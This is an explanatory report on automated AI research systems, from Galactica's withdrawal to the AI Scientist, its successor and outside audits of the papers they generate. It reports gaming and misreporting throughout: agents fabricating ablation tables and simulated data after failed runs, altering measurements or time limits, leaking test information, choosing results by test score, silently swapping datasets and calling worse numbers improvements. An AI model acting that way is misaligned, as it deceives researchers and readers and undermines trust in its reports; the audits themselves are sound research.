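OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, about two weeks after the Galactica launch. ChatGPT also gave fluent, confident answers that were false, and users noticed quickly, but OpenAI kept it online. VentureBeat reports that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

People have offered several explanations:

- **Accuracy.** Pineau said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, but VentureBeat gives no measurement. If she is right, ChatGPT did not succeed by being more truthful.
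- **Timing.** Lambert suggested that the field had not yet settled what a language model demo should look like. It can hardly have settled this in two weeks.
- **Reputation.** Ng and Taylor both thought that distrust of Meta had played a part. Ng observed that Stability AI, a less familiar company, had released its image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and little criticism. But people do not usually consult a generated picture for facts, so the comparison changes the product along with the company.
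- **Interface.** Taylor gave much of the credit to the chat format. In a conversation, a user can question an answer or ask for another, whereas Galactica often delivered something that looked like a finished article.

In August 2022, Meta had released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that soon produced antisemitic stereotypes and false claims about elections. The press criticized it, but Meta did not take it down within days. Since the company and the year were the same, distrust of Meta can't fully explain why it withdrew Galactica. The difference in what Meta claimed for the two systems is a better explanation. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues note that Meta made more modest claims for BlenderBot and documented its limitations in more detail.

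This explanation also fits ChatGPT. OpenAI said in its announcement that the model sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers and that fixing this was "challenging". Galactica's website also had a warning, but it appeared next to a promise of scientific knowledge. Scientists tested Galactica on their own subjects, where they could recognize a false answer immediately. Many of ChatGPT's users wanted a poem or a polite email, where a wrong date matters much less. Pineau similarly blamed a gap between what people expected and what the research could do, but she described the release as low-key, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's post.

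Comparing the two demos is not a controlled experiment, because they differed in company, interface, training and advertised purpose. Taylor doubts that a better model or more training on human feedback would have saved Galactica at Meta. ChatGPT's popularity is also not evidence that its answers were safe to put in a paper.

### What remained available

Meta paused the website but left the models available to researchers who wanted to study them or reproduce the paper's results. People could still download all five sizes under a license that barred commercial use. The largest needed a server with several expensive graphics processors, but the smaller ones needed much less hardware. By November 24, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face had put Galactica back online without the original interface, according to LifeArchitect's *The Memo* (2022). Shane, who had missed the official demo,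 ran her experiments on the released models. Anyone determined to generate fake papers with Galactica could therefore still do so after the pause.

Meta released its next language model, Llama, more carefully in February 2023. Researchers had to fill out a form to get it, and when someone asked why, LeCun blamed the vitriol over Galactica. About a week later, someone posted a link to Llama's parameters on the message board 4chan.

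## How an AI scientist system produces a paper

Galactica could describe an experiment but could not run one. In August 2024, Sakana AI and researchers at Oxford, the University of British Columbia (UBC) and the Vector Institute in Canada released a system that could run experiments. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented it as the first comprehensive framework for fully automatic scientific discovery. The system works only in machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program and needs no laboratory.

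Lu and colleagues documented one of the system's runs from the first idea to the final review. The run was about diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures or, in this small-scale case, into points that form a shape.

### What people supply

Before The AI Scientist can start, someone has to write a template for it, consisting of a program that trains and tests a small standard model, a program that draws graphs, and an empty paper with section headings. Lu and colleagues prepared three templates. One trains diffusion models, another trains small language models, and the third is for studying grokking, in which a model suddenly does well on unseen examples long after it has mastered its training examples.

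*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later account of both versions of the system, includes the program from the diffusion template. The program trains a model on four sets of points (a circle, a line, two half-moons and a dinosaur) and saves four measurements for each: training time, time needed to generate new points, prediction error and KL divergence. KL divergence estimates how far the distribution of the generated points is from that of the real ones, so lower is better.

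The user also supplies one or two seed ideas as examples, such as changing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). Beel and colleagues had expected a written request to be enough, but they spent about 15 hours building a template for their film-rating experiment and another 10 preparing seed ideas, reviewing the output and making refinements. The system produced seven papers, at an average of $6 each in language model fees.

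The template limits what the system can study, but it is also a safeguard because a person has chosen the data, decided what to measure and run the baseline before the AI Scientist starts.

### Ideas and the novelty check

The system first sends a language model a written instruction, or prompt, along with the template's program and any earlier ideas. The prompt casts the model as an ambitious PhD student who wants to publish a significant paper. The model returns a title, an experimental plan and its own scores from 1 to 10 for interest, feasibility and novelty. It can revise the idea up to three times.

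In the documented run, the idea was to split the part of a diffusion model that removes noise into two branches, one for overall shape and one for local detail, balanced by a learned weight. The language model scored this idea 9 for interest, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such scores tend to be too high.

A separate novelty check then searches the literature:

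1. The language model reads the idea and writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers.
2. Semantic Scholar returns up to 10 papers with their abstracts.
3. The model either decides whether the idea is novel or writes another query, for at most 10 rounds.

The model therefore gets at most 100 search results and no full papers. It is instructed to call an idea novel if, after enough searching, it has found no paper that overlaps significantly. So an idea counts as novel whenever the search finds no such paper, even if the queries were poor. The prompt also advises that a query works best if the model can recall the target paper's exact title or authors, which makes the check better at finding papers the model can already name than ones it can't.

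With Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model, the system produced 154 ideas across the three templates, including the seed ideas, and 146 passed the novelty check. Lu and colleagues caution that each model judged its own ideas. They also found that different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas. The check would not catch this because it searches published papers, not the output of other runs. In Beel and colleagues' test, the check passed all twelve ideas, including some well-known techniques.

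### Running the experiments

The next step uses Aider, a coding assistant that edits program files on instructions from a language model. In 2024, with the best models, it fixed 18.9% of the real software problems in a standard test, a result Lu and colleagues considered remarkable.

Aider receives the idea, the template and the baseline results, and plans up to five experiments. For each one, it edits the template's program. The surrounding software runs it with a fixed command and saves the results in a numbered folder. If the program crashes or takes more than two hours, the software sends the error message to Aider, which gets up to four more attempts. If the run succeeds, Aider receives the results, writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal and plans the next experiment.

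The numbers in those folders come from programs that really ran, but many ideas never get this far. When the system used Claude, 146 ideas passed the novelty check, 83 of them led to successful experiments, and all 83 became papers. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 69 ideas led to successful experiments but only 45 became papers, largely because the model often made errors in the typesetting code.

The prompt tells Aider that it need not rerun the baseline. This is reasonable as long as Aider changes only the method, but the file it edits also sets the length of training and calculates the scores. If Aider changes those, the old baseline is no longer a fair comparison, and no later step is designed to detect this. Lu and colleagues report that the system sometimes changed a measurement and then compared the result with the baseline as if the measurement were the same. The system also had too few experiments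 to control properly for model size or computing time. In the documented run, the new method added a second branch as large as the original network, so some of its advantage may have come from size alone.

When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the AI Scientist tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster.

### From results to text

Aider next edits the program that draws the graphs, which reads the saved results. The program plots only the runs that Aider has labeled, so Aider also chooses which runs to show. Aider then writes a detailed note on what each graph shows. The 2024 version could not process images, so it wrote these notes from the code and the numbers without seeing the graphs.

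Aider writes the paper from the notes and graphs. It fills in the empty template one section at a time, from the introduction to the conclusion, and reviews each section once as it goes. Its instructions are to use only real results and real citations. The system then searches Semantic Scholar for related work in up to 20 rounds and copies the bibliographic details of the papers it selects directly into the reference list. These references are to real papers, unlike many of Galactica's, but they may not support the sentences that cite them.

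Finally, the software converts the text into a finished document. If a missing bracket stops the conversion, the software sends the error message back to Aider for correction, up to five times. A wrong number causes no error message, so the only protections against one at this stage are the instruction to use real results and the inclusion of those results in the text the model is working from.

In the documented run, Lu and colleagues compared the paper's main table with the logs by hand and found that every number matched to three decimal places. On the dinosaur dataset, for example, the KL divergence fell from 0.989 to 0.862, which the paper correctly called a 12.8% reduction. The paper also reported every experiment, including intermediate ones that a human author would probably have dropped.

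Other statements in the paper were wrong:

- It named the wrong model of graphics processor. The real one appeared nowhere in the material the system had, so the language model supplied a plausible name. It guessed the version of a software library in the same way.
- On the half-moons, the KL divergence rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which is worse. The paper called this a "3.3% improvement".
- The method was supposed to expand each point from two coordinates to four for the detail branch, but the code then used only two of the four.

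The first error resembles Galactica's. The second was a wrong word, and the numbers were correct, so tracing them to the logs would not have revealed it. Finding the third required reading the code. The check by hand is good evidence that a language model can copy results accurately when it has them, but it covers only one paper, which the builders had selected.

### The built-in reviewer

The last component is an AI reviewer. It extracts the text from the finished paper, uses GPT-4o to write five reviews based on the guidelines of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and merges them into one. The merged review contains scores, strengths, weaknesses and a recommendation to accept or reject the paper.

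The reviewer receives no code, logs or images. It gave the documented paper a 5 out of 10 and recommended rejection. Its review included sensible criticisms of the simple datasets and the increased computation. It also included a request for a clearer explanation of an "autoencoder aggregator", although the code that Lu and colleagues print for the new method contains no autoencoder.

Lu and colleagues claimed that this reviewer performed at a near-human level, measured by how well it agreed with conference decisions rather than whether it detected false results. They designed the system to use reviews when searching for new ideas, but in the published experiments they generated all the ideas first to save time, so the reviews influenced none of them.

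### What the second version changed

In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a code template. The new version starts from a broad topic and writes something like a short grant proposal, searching the literature as it writes, not only afterward. It then writes the baseline program itself. Where possible, it downloads data from Hugging Face, which offers many datasets already divided into training, validation and test sets. A language model also chooses the measurements. The system can cover more subjects, but it no longer has the tested baseline and the measurement that a person supplied in the 2024 version.

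The first version tried one experiment after another, and each change built on the last. The second uses a tree search, so it can pursue several attempts in parallel and return to an earlier one. Each attempt, or node, consists of a plan, a program, its results and its graphs. If the program crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it runs, a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, checks the graphs. The system also marks the node as buggy if a graph has a problem such as a missing legend or a misleading axis. It then picks several nodes to develop further. Sometimes it picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise, a language model chooses the most promising node based on scores, how training went and the quality of the graphs.

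The search has four stages:

1. Get a simple version working.
2. Tune its settings.
3. Carry out the main experiments.
4. Run ablations, which remove or change one part of a method to see how much it matters.

Each stage starts from the best node of the previous stage. The system also repeats the selected experiments with different random starting numbers and calculates the average and spread of the results. This improves on the first version by removing some of the luck involved in picking the best of many attempts. Some luck remains because the repeats normally use the same data on which the selected experiments did well.

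Yamada and colleagues (2026) print a prompt used during the search to have a language model identify the biggest problem with an experiment. The prompt includes the instruction, "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor because we'll take care of that later."

The way results get into the paper also changed. A program draws the final graphs from the saved data files, under an instruction not to invent data. The model that writes the text receives experiment summaries written by another language model. One printed example concerns a method for training image classifiers to ignore misleading colors. The summary of the first stage reports an accuracy of 69.57% on the group of images where the method did worst and describes this as a "significant improvement". Its list of key results contains no baseline score, so a reader cannot tell whether accuracy improved or by how much. In the second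 stage, the method did better than ordinary training on colored digits (95.4% against 94.4%) but slightly worse on colored pictures of clothing (31.1% against 31.5%).

After the first draft, the writing model must answer a list of questions, including whether the paper covers all relevant details from the summaries "without hallucinating". This is closer to a comparison with the run records than any step in the first version of the system. But the language model is checking its own text against summaries that may already contain errors. The vision-language model also checks whether captions match their graphs. Since the graphs come from the data files, this indirectly checks some statements, but not numbers that appear only in the text.

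The system keeps the records needed for a stricter check. It saves the code, measurements, error messages and evaluations for every node in a structured file, which Yamada and colleagues say makes the experiments reproducible and auditable.

### What the builders claim

*Nature* published *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, by Lu, Lu and colleagues, in March 2026. Sakana AI called the publication a "substantial milestone". According to UBC's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), the system can take a project from idea to self-evaluation "all without the assistance of humans".

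This is true within a single run, but people chose which runs to use. To produce three papers for a workshop (a smaller meeting attached to a conference), the builders had the second version generate about 40 ideas and picked three. They ran each idea several times and selected the best resulting manuscripts. One of the three papers scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold.

Yamada and colleagues (2025) compare themselves to a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. Nobody edited the code, results or text, and the system would have produced the same papers, along with many others, without the selection. This is a fair defense of the claim that the system wrote the papers. They also state that they wanted to know whether it could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it does so.

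Besides saving money, the selection included a scientific check that the system did not reliably do for itself. One criterion was whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors, so people had to compare the proposal with the program.

The builders' papers are more cautious than the announcements. In 2024, Lu and colleagues advised readers not to take the AI Scientist's results "at face value" and to treat its papers as hints for further work. They compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea but may not understand why it works. The 2026 paper lists naive ideas, incorrect implementations, a lack of rigor and inaccurate citations among the common failures. It adds that overconfident errors might persist and keep people from reliably trusting the output.

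The builders also expect rapid improvement as language models get better. Jeff Clune, one of the senior authors, hopes for communities of AI agents that build on one another's discoveries and bring about "the next major scientific revolution", according to UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026). Yamada and colleagues find that newer models write better papers, but they scored the papers with their own AI reviewer, which reads the paper and not the records.

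### How other systems divide the work

Other developers have divided the work between people and software differently. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists what people supplied to several systems and how they checked the output. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes another system, made up of six agents (language models with separate tasks) that pass files to one another.

| System | Human help | Experiments | Checks |
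|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | Template and seed ideas | Runs its own code | AI reviewer |
| AI Scientist-v2 (2025) | Topic, choice of ideas and of finished papers | Runs its own code, with repeats | Image feedback, AI reviewer, workshop reviewers |
| Six-agent system (2026) | People stopped most failed experiments | Claude Code, a coding assistant, runs them | An agent revises failed experiments but seldom had to |
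| Google's Co-Scientist and a FutureHouse system (2026) | Research goal | Human collaborators run them | Laboratory results |
| ScientistTwo (2026) | Problems from published papers, with data and measurements | Runs its own code, including ablations | AI reviewers, human scores for some of the output |

The two systems in the fourth row automate less than the others but have the strongest check, because a hypothesis must pass an experiment that people carry out. ScientistTwo comes closer to producing a complete paper and includes a simulated exchange between authors and reviewers. Earlier researchers chose the data and measurements for its problems, which leaves less room for a poorly designed test than in the AI Scientist-v2. But the simulated exchange can't replace comparing the paper with the run records, since the language models on both sides can argue fluently about a number that no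 run produced.

The six-agent system ran experiments automatically, but people still helped manage them, ending most of the failed ones before the revision agent ran.

### Where a false result can now come from

Unlike Galactica, the AI Scientist can read the result of a new experiment from a file. If its paper reports a false result, the error therefore occurred either in the experiment or at some step between the experiment and the text.

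An early version of Lu and colleagues' writing prompt asked for confidence intervals (ranges that express statistical uncertainty) and ablations in every paper. The system had not always run the extra experiments, and it sometimes invented an entire table of ablation results. Lu and colleagues say they solved this by telling the system to include only results it had directly observed. Searching the result files would also have exposed the invented table.

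The researchers found a fault in the language-model template, which trains a small model to predict the next character of a text. Some of the AI Scientist's ideas changed the program in a way that subtly leaked information about the coming characters to the model. The scores improved because the leak made the task easier. Checking a paper against the log would not have revealed this, since the paper could report the scores exactly as they were logged.

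## What outside testers found in early generated papers

Lu and colleagues tested the AI Scientist on topics they had prepared themselves. In 2025, other researchers tested it and similar systems on new topics and compared the papers with the code behind them. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Audits from 2026 cover newer models and trace individual numbers in the papers back to the experimental runs.

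### Twelve ideas about recommending films

Beel and colleagues published what was, to their knowledge, the first comprehensive independent test of the AI Scientist. They tested it with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on a topic from their own field, reducing the energy use of recommender systems, which predict what a person will like. The template trained a simple recommender on one set of film ratings and needed no graphics processor. A third-year computer science student installed the software in about five hours and ran the experiments.

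The testers supplied two seed ideas: adapting the learning rate during training, and e-fold cross-validation, a way to measure a model's performance with less computation. The AI Scientist added ten ideas of its own, and all twelve passed its novelty check.

The testers knew that the check was wrong to call the seed ideas new. Adaptive learning rates are a standard technique, and Beel's group had published papers on e-fold cross-validation in 2024. At least two of the system's own ideas were also well established, including micro-batching, which updates a model after each small group of examples. Beel and colleagues accept that some of the others may be new to recommender systems, though many only apply a known technique to that field. The check had occasionally rejected ideas in earlier trials.

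The mistake about e-fold cross-validation is the most revealing. Semantic Scholar listed papers containing that exact term, which was also in the title of the seed idea. The papers were probably too recent to be in GPT-4o's training data, so the system had to find them by searching. It didn't find them, and the paper it wrote on the subject didn't cite them.

### Seven papers

Five of the twelve ideas never produced a result because the system could not fix its coding errors and often cycled through flawed versions of the same program. For the other seven, the first round of editing added an average of 529 characters to a 6,260-character program, or about 8%. The four later rounds added 118, 83, 66 and 21. Beel and colleagues see this as a sign of limited adaptability. That is reasonable for a system meant to devise new methods, but small changes are not a fault in themselves, because careful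 experimenters often change one setting at a time to see its effect.

Each of the seven experiments became a paper of six to eight pages. The median paper had five references, and only 5 of the 34 total references dated from 2020 or later. Four papers had visible defects such as missing figures, repeated passages or unfinished sections. One paper still contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here."

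Four of the seven papers also contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers, in both experimental settings and results. This count does not separate fabricated results from misattributed ones. Seven papers are also too few to give a reliable rate. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

Some of the conclusions would have been unsupported even if the numbers were correct. One paper presented a supposedly energy-saving method as a success because training took 115 seconds instead of 116 and the predictions improved slightly. That time difference is less than 1%, and the same program's running time can easily vary by that much between runs. The method also used more memory, which the paper did not discuss.

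### The e-fold experiment

In k-fold cross-validation, researchers divide their data into k equal parts. They train the model k times, each time leaving out a different part to test on, and then average the k scores. E-fold cross-validation replaces the fixed k with a number e that the program chooses as it goes. With ten parts, for example, the program can stop after four rounds if the scores already agree closely, and skip the other six.

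E-fold can save energy, and ideally its result will be close to that of k-fold. It cannot improve the model's predictions, because both procedures only measure the model.

The AI Scientist planned to test e at 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2. The system also did not rerun the k-fold baseline. Its instructions allowed this, but the template had measured its model on a single split of the data, so a fair comparison probably required a new k-fold run. Without one, e-fold appeared to perform better than k-fold, which Beel and colleagues call impossible.

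The testers' count of code changes is consistent with an experiment that stopped developing early. The program grew by 818 characters in the first round and stayed the same length for the next four. But replacing a 2 with a 3 also leaves the length unchanged, so only reading the code could show whether the value of e had changed.

A reader who understood cross-validation could have rejected the claimed advantage without seeing any records, but finding out that e never changed required access to the program. Comparing the paper's numbers with the result files might not have revealed either problem. The testers were unusually well placed to notice because they had invented the method the paper described, which few readers of a generated paper will have done.

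### What a $6 paper costs

Besides the $6 in fees, each paper took about three and a half hours of human work, not counting installation. Beel and colleagues estimate that a paper of this quality would take an undergraduate 20 to 40 hours and an experienced researcher 10 to 20, which makes the AI Scientist 3 to 11 times faster.

The advantage shrinks if wrong numbers make a paper useless. Dividing the money and time spent on all seven papers among the three in which the testers reported no wrong numbers gives $14 and more than eight hours per paper. Someone would also have to check all seven to identify those three.

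The testers still judged the system favorably, calling it a significant leap forward and describing its faults as technical hurdles that developers would probably overcome. They compared the papers to the work of an "unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline" and thought that an instructor who didn't look at the code might give one a passing grade. They recommended that journals and conferences not accept papers generated entirely by AI for now. They acknowledged that they had used only one dataset, one research area and one template, so their results are weak evidence of how the AI Scientist would perform elsewhere.

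### What the 80% figure counts

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of subjects, with 201 research tasks based on the descriptions of workshops at three major machine-learning conferences. The team also built MLR-Agent, a simple AI scientist system in which language models write the ideas, proposals and papers. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, does the experiments.

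The paper's abstract gives 80% as an example of how often coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results. That figure comes from 10 of the 201 tasks. To keep the work manageable, Chen and colleagues ran experiments only on these ten, which they selected by hand and most of which concerned trustworthy AI. In eight, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real experiment. Even if the ten tasks had been a random sample, the range for the true rate would be about 44% to 97%. The result is good evidence that the problem was common in this setup, but not that four in five generated papers in general had it.

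An AI judge using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the eight cases. It had access to the code and logs as well as the paper. Ten people who had reviewed for major conferences also assessed the papers, two for each paper. They noticed some false results because the numbers were implausible. One reviewer pointed out that random sampling should have scored close to 0.5, but the paper gave 0.65. The AI judge found more cases than the human reviewers, who mostly read only the papers.

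A human reviewer doubted one paper's R² scores, which measure how much of the variation in the data a model explains. Chen and colleagues checked the logs and found that the coding agent had failed to run the experiment and had then generated simulated results. This often happened after a program crashed or when required software was missing.

The agent's instructions included "Do not use synthetic results or generate any fake data." They also required scripts that ran without errors, results for all baselines, and tables and figures containing data, but did not explain how to report that an experiment could not be run. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent has learned to prioritize output that looks complete. The instructions may have made this worse, much as tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing. Repeating the ten tasks with explicit permission to report failure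 would help separate the two explanations.

Simulated results are harder to catch than numbers a model writes straight into a paper, because a program produced and saved them, and a search of the result files would find each number under the right label. The fault is in the code, which makes up the data the experiment was supposed to measure. Simulation is legitimate only if the paper says the data are simulated.

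Papers by the best of three models averaged 7.75 out of 10 for clarity but only 4.05 for soundness. The two judging models often disagreed, so the exact scores deserve little weight and are much weaker evidence of a problem than made-up data in a program. Gemini gave papers written with OpenAI's o4-mini an average of 2.0 for soundness, while Claude gave them 5.6. For papers by the AI Scientist-v2, Gemini gave 5.0 and Claude gave 2.4.

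### A second count, with human verification

Chen and colleagues also compared MLR-Agent with the AI Scientist-v2 on the same ten tasks. AI judges looked for four kinds of error in each paper, and human annotators then verified the evidence:

- **Faked results** appeared in more than half of each system's papers.
- **Methods that the paper described but the code did not implement** were also in more than half. Nearly all of the AI Scientist-v2's papers had both this fault and faked results.
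- **Incorrect or nonexistent references** appeared in half of MLR-Agent's papers and in fewer of the AI Scientist-v2's.
- **Mathematical errors** were rare.

The annotators could reject false alarms, but they started from what the judges had flagged, so errors that both judges missed were probably not counted. The AI Scientist-v2 also ran entirely on o4-mini and had only one attempt at each task. Single attempts show what the system normally produced better than the workshop papers its builders selected.

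### New wording for existing ideas

Beel and colleagues recognized old ideas because they knew the field. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi organized a larger search of this kind in *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025). They asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that resembled 50 research documents generated by language models. Previous studies had usually asked experts to rate how novel an idea seemed, and an old idea passes that test more easily if the expert doesn't know the original.

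The experts found that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step for step or borrowed significantly from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed these cases with the original papers' authors. The documents did not credit their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors did not reliably catch the borrowing.

"Plagiarism" is a debatable word for this, since a system can arrive at an old idea without copying a particular paper. The effect on readers is similar, though, because the paper claims as new something others have already done.

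### When the builders checked their own papers

The builders of one system made the most detailed comparison of papers with code from this period. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Tokyo system that starts from a published paper and its code and looks for an improvement. This task is narrower than the AI Scientist's and closer to what a new research student might do. The system used Claude Code with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.

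The team gave the system three published papers, two of them by members of the team, and it generated six new papers from each. One of the builders then read the text, results and code and chose the best paper from each group of six. In one group, the builder rejected two papers that an AI reviewer had scored higher than the chosen one, because they contained more false numbers and claims.

Miyai and colleagues compared the three chosen papers with the code and results. They found no references to nonexistent papers and no methods that leaked test data. The references improved in large part because the system started with the published paper's reference list and took new entries from Semantic Scholar. Some of the new references were still irrelevant to the sentences that cited them, because the system had read only their abstracts.

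The comparison turned up many other misstatements. These examples come from two of the papers:

| In the generated paper | In the actual work |
|---|---|
| The title and abstract feature a "multi-scale" analysis. | The code contained it as an option, but the experiment did not use it. |
| Removing a schedule that lowers two settings during training costs 0.9 points. | The experiment reversed the schedule instead of removing it. |
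| The researchers also experimented with a second scoring method. | No such experiment took place. |
| Training used 16 images per class. | It used one. |
| A chart shows "dramatic" changes. | The difference is small and hard to see. |

The 0.9 points in the second row is misattributed from a different experiment. Miyai and colleagues classify the first row as an ambiguous description of the method, which seems too lenient because the unused component is in the paper's title.

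They also observe that invented experiments tended to appear in the supporting analysis rather than the main results. Readers look most closely at the main results, so even a careful reviewer could miss the invented experiments.

### Problems that selection removed

Miyai and colleagues report that the system often produced invalid methods during development. None of the three papers uses a leaking method, but they were the best of 18, chosen after an expert had looked at the code.

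In one case, the coding agent wrote methods for telling pictures of familiar kinds of objects from pictures of unfamiliar kinds. Test programs in this field process pictures in batches, and by convention each batch contains only one of the two groups. The agent's methods adjusted each picture's score using statistics for its whole batch. Those statistics reflected which group the batch came from, which they would not do in a real mixture of pictures, so the measured improvement was false. Miyai and colleagues say a specialist would recognize the mistake immediately, and they expect such errors to persist even as coding agents improve.

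During revision, when an AI reviewer commented that a paper had too few ablations, the writing agent often invented some, and the paper's review score went up. To prevent this, the team told the agent not to invent data and gave it a structured summary of the real results, with a detailed description of each experiment. The summary was particularly important because the agent tended to invent results despite the instruction when it lacked enough correct information.

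This makes it harder to rely on the remedy Lu and colleagues reported for the AI Scientist, which was to tell the system to include only results it had observed. Chen and colleagues' coding agent broke a similar rule. Even with both remedies in place, the chosen Jr. AI Scientist papers described experiments that never happened. Miyai and colleagues advise against using their system to prepare real conference submissions and consider human verification necessary for any generated paper.

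## Failures and choices that the finished paper leaves out

Miyai and colleagues found their system's invalid methods by reading its code. Such problems are harder to find from the paper alone, because it can report numbers from real runs without mentioning the datasets the system passed over, the data it replaced or the versions it discarded.

Luo and colleagues built controlled tests for four faults of this kind and ran them on the AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, a system designed to carry out researchers' own ideas with as much or as little human feedback as they like. They invented a task because the language models might have seen the answers to well-known datasets in training, or picked a dataset because it was popular. In this task, a program receives a row of colored shapes and must accept or reject it according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth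 symbol is red". The researchers controlled the rule, the difficulty and the share of wrong labels, so they knew what results an honest experiment could produce. An AI auditor given only the papers detected the four faults barely better than chance.

### Choosing the datasets

For the first test, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless five-letter names and listed them in a new random order for each run. Each came with a supposed best previous score, which was higher for the easier datasets. The system had to pick four to test its method on. Picking only easy ones would produce high scores but give little evidence of how the method performs on harder ones.

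Agent Laboratory explicitly chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. Random selection would pick the first four about once in 4,845 runs. The list was in random order, so this did not favor easy or hard datasets. Removing the previous scores from the prompt lowered the rate only slightly, to 79.6%.

The AI Scientist-v2 favored easy datasets, but only when it could see previous scores on them. It chose from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47.1% of the time with the scores and 18.0% of the time without them. The system may simply have treated a high score as the mark of a good dataset. The pattern also looks like an attempt to inflate the results, but easy datasets are poorly suited to showing a large improvement, since a previous score of 95% leaves at most five points to gain.

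Luo and colleagues ended these runs before the systems wrote any papers, so the test can't show what a paper would have disclosed. But even if a paper named every dataset used, readers would not know from the names that these were the first four on a longer list.

### A ceiling on honest scores

To test for leakage, the researchers secretly flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the sequences, either in the validation and test sets only or in the training set as well. If 30% of the test labels are wrong, a program that has learned the hidden rule perfectly will disagree with those labels and score 70%. A score far above that means the program used the test labels or the system tested it on other data.

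In 20 runs of each system, Luo and colleagues found undocumented changes to the data but no case of training on the test data. In one run, Agent Laboratory scored 71.0% against a ceiling of 70%, and the code showed that it had used only part of the dataset. In another, it generated its own dataset and reported 66.0%, which was under the ceiling and would not have looked suspicious. According to its logs, it did this for faster training or prototyping, but neither paper mentioned the change.

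The AI Scientist-v2 subsampled or replaced the data in five of its 20 runs, although its instructions included a script for loading the full dataset. In three of those runs the ceiling was 80%, and the system scored 80.3%, 100% and 100%. In the other two the ceiling was 70%, and it scored 97.48% and 100%. Some of the papers did not disclose what data the system had used. The prompt had presented the ceiling as the best previous score, so a reader could mistake 100% against the 70% ceiling for a 30-point breakthrough.

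These numbers are misattributed. A program did score 100%, but on different data from what the reader will assume. Agent Laboratory at least didn't hide weak results. Eight of its 20 test scores were 56% or lower, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

### Choosing what to measure

Luo and colleagues next defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy. One gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes, and the other to sequences with many different colors:

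weighted accuracy = total weight of correctly sorted sequences / total weight of all sequences

A sequence with four shapes and one color counts four times in the shape-weighted score and once in the color-weighted score. The researchers could lower either score by flipping labels among the sequences with the most shapes or the most colors. When they flipped labels among those with the most colors, a simple trial program scored 66.6% on the shape-weighted version and 61.6% on the color-weighted one. A system that looked for flattering numbers would then report only the shape-weighted score.

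Agent Laboratory's choice of score depended mostly on which one the prompt listed first. When the shape-weighted score came first, it used only that score in all 20 runs, even when it was the less flattering one. When the color-weighted score came first, it used both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it used only the shape-weighted score, which was the more flattering one each time, but three runs are too few to establish a pattern. The AI Scientist-v2 used both scores in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, substituting measures such as training loss (the error on the training data). Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. Readers of a finished paper would see the measures it used but would not know that the task had asked for others.

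### Choosing the winner by its test score

Both systems produce several candidate experiments and use a scoring step, which has access to the test scores, to decide which one to develop or report. To find out whether the test scores affected this choice, Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects, whose rankings were the same on training, validation and test data. They reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on the training and validation data had the worst test score. A system that didn't use test scores would still choose the same candidates.

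Both systems chose differently in the reversed trials. Agent Laboratory picked the candidate with the best training and validation scores in 78.5% of the original trials and 43.5% of the reversed ones. The AI Scientist-v2 did so in 82.0% of the original trials and 31.5% of the reversed ones. In 49.0% of the reversed trials, it picked the candidate that was worst on everything except the test, which it had never done in the original trials.

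The 200 trials per condition reused the same 20 projects, so they are less informative than trials on 200 separate projects would be. Because the scores were reversed, the best method on the validation data came last on the test data, which would make a researcher suspect a bug. The researcher should then look for the bug rather than choose the winner on the test data. Luo and colleagues tested the scoring step by itself, so there were no papers to check for disclosure.

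### The size of the false gain

How much the best of several equally good methods gains through luck depends on the size of the test set. If the baseline and every method sort 80% of cases correctly, each measured score on n cases varies around 80% with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

The standard deviation of a score is about 1.26 percentage points on 1,000 cases, the size of the test sets in Luo and colleagues' first experiment, and 0.4 points on 10,000, the size in the others. If the scores vary independently, the best of ten will be about 1.54 standard deviations too high on average. A system that reports the best of ten scores on 1,000 cases will therefore show an average gain of about 1.9 points when the true gain is zero.

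| Equally good methods tried | Average false gain, 1,000 test cases | Average false gain, 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 2.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |

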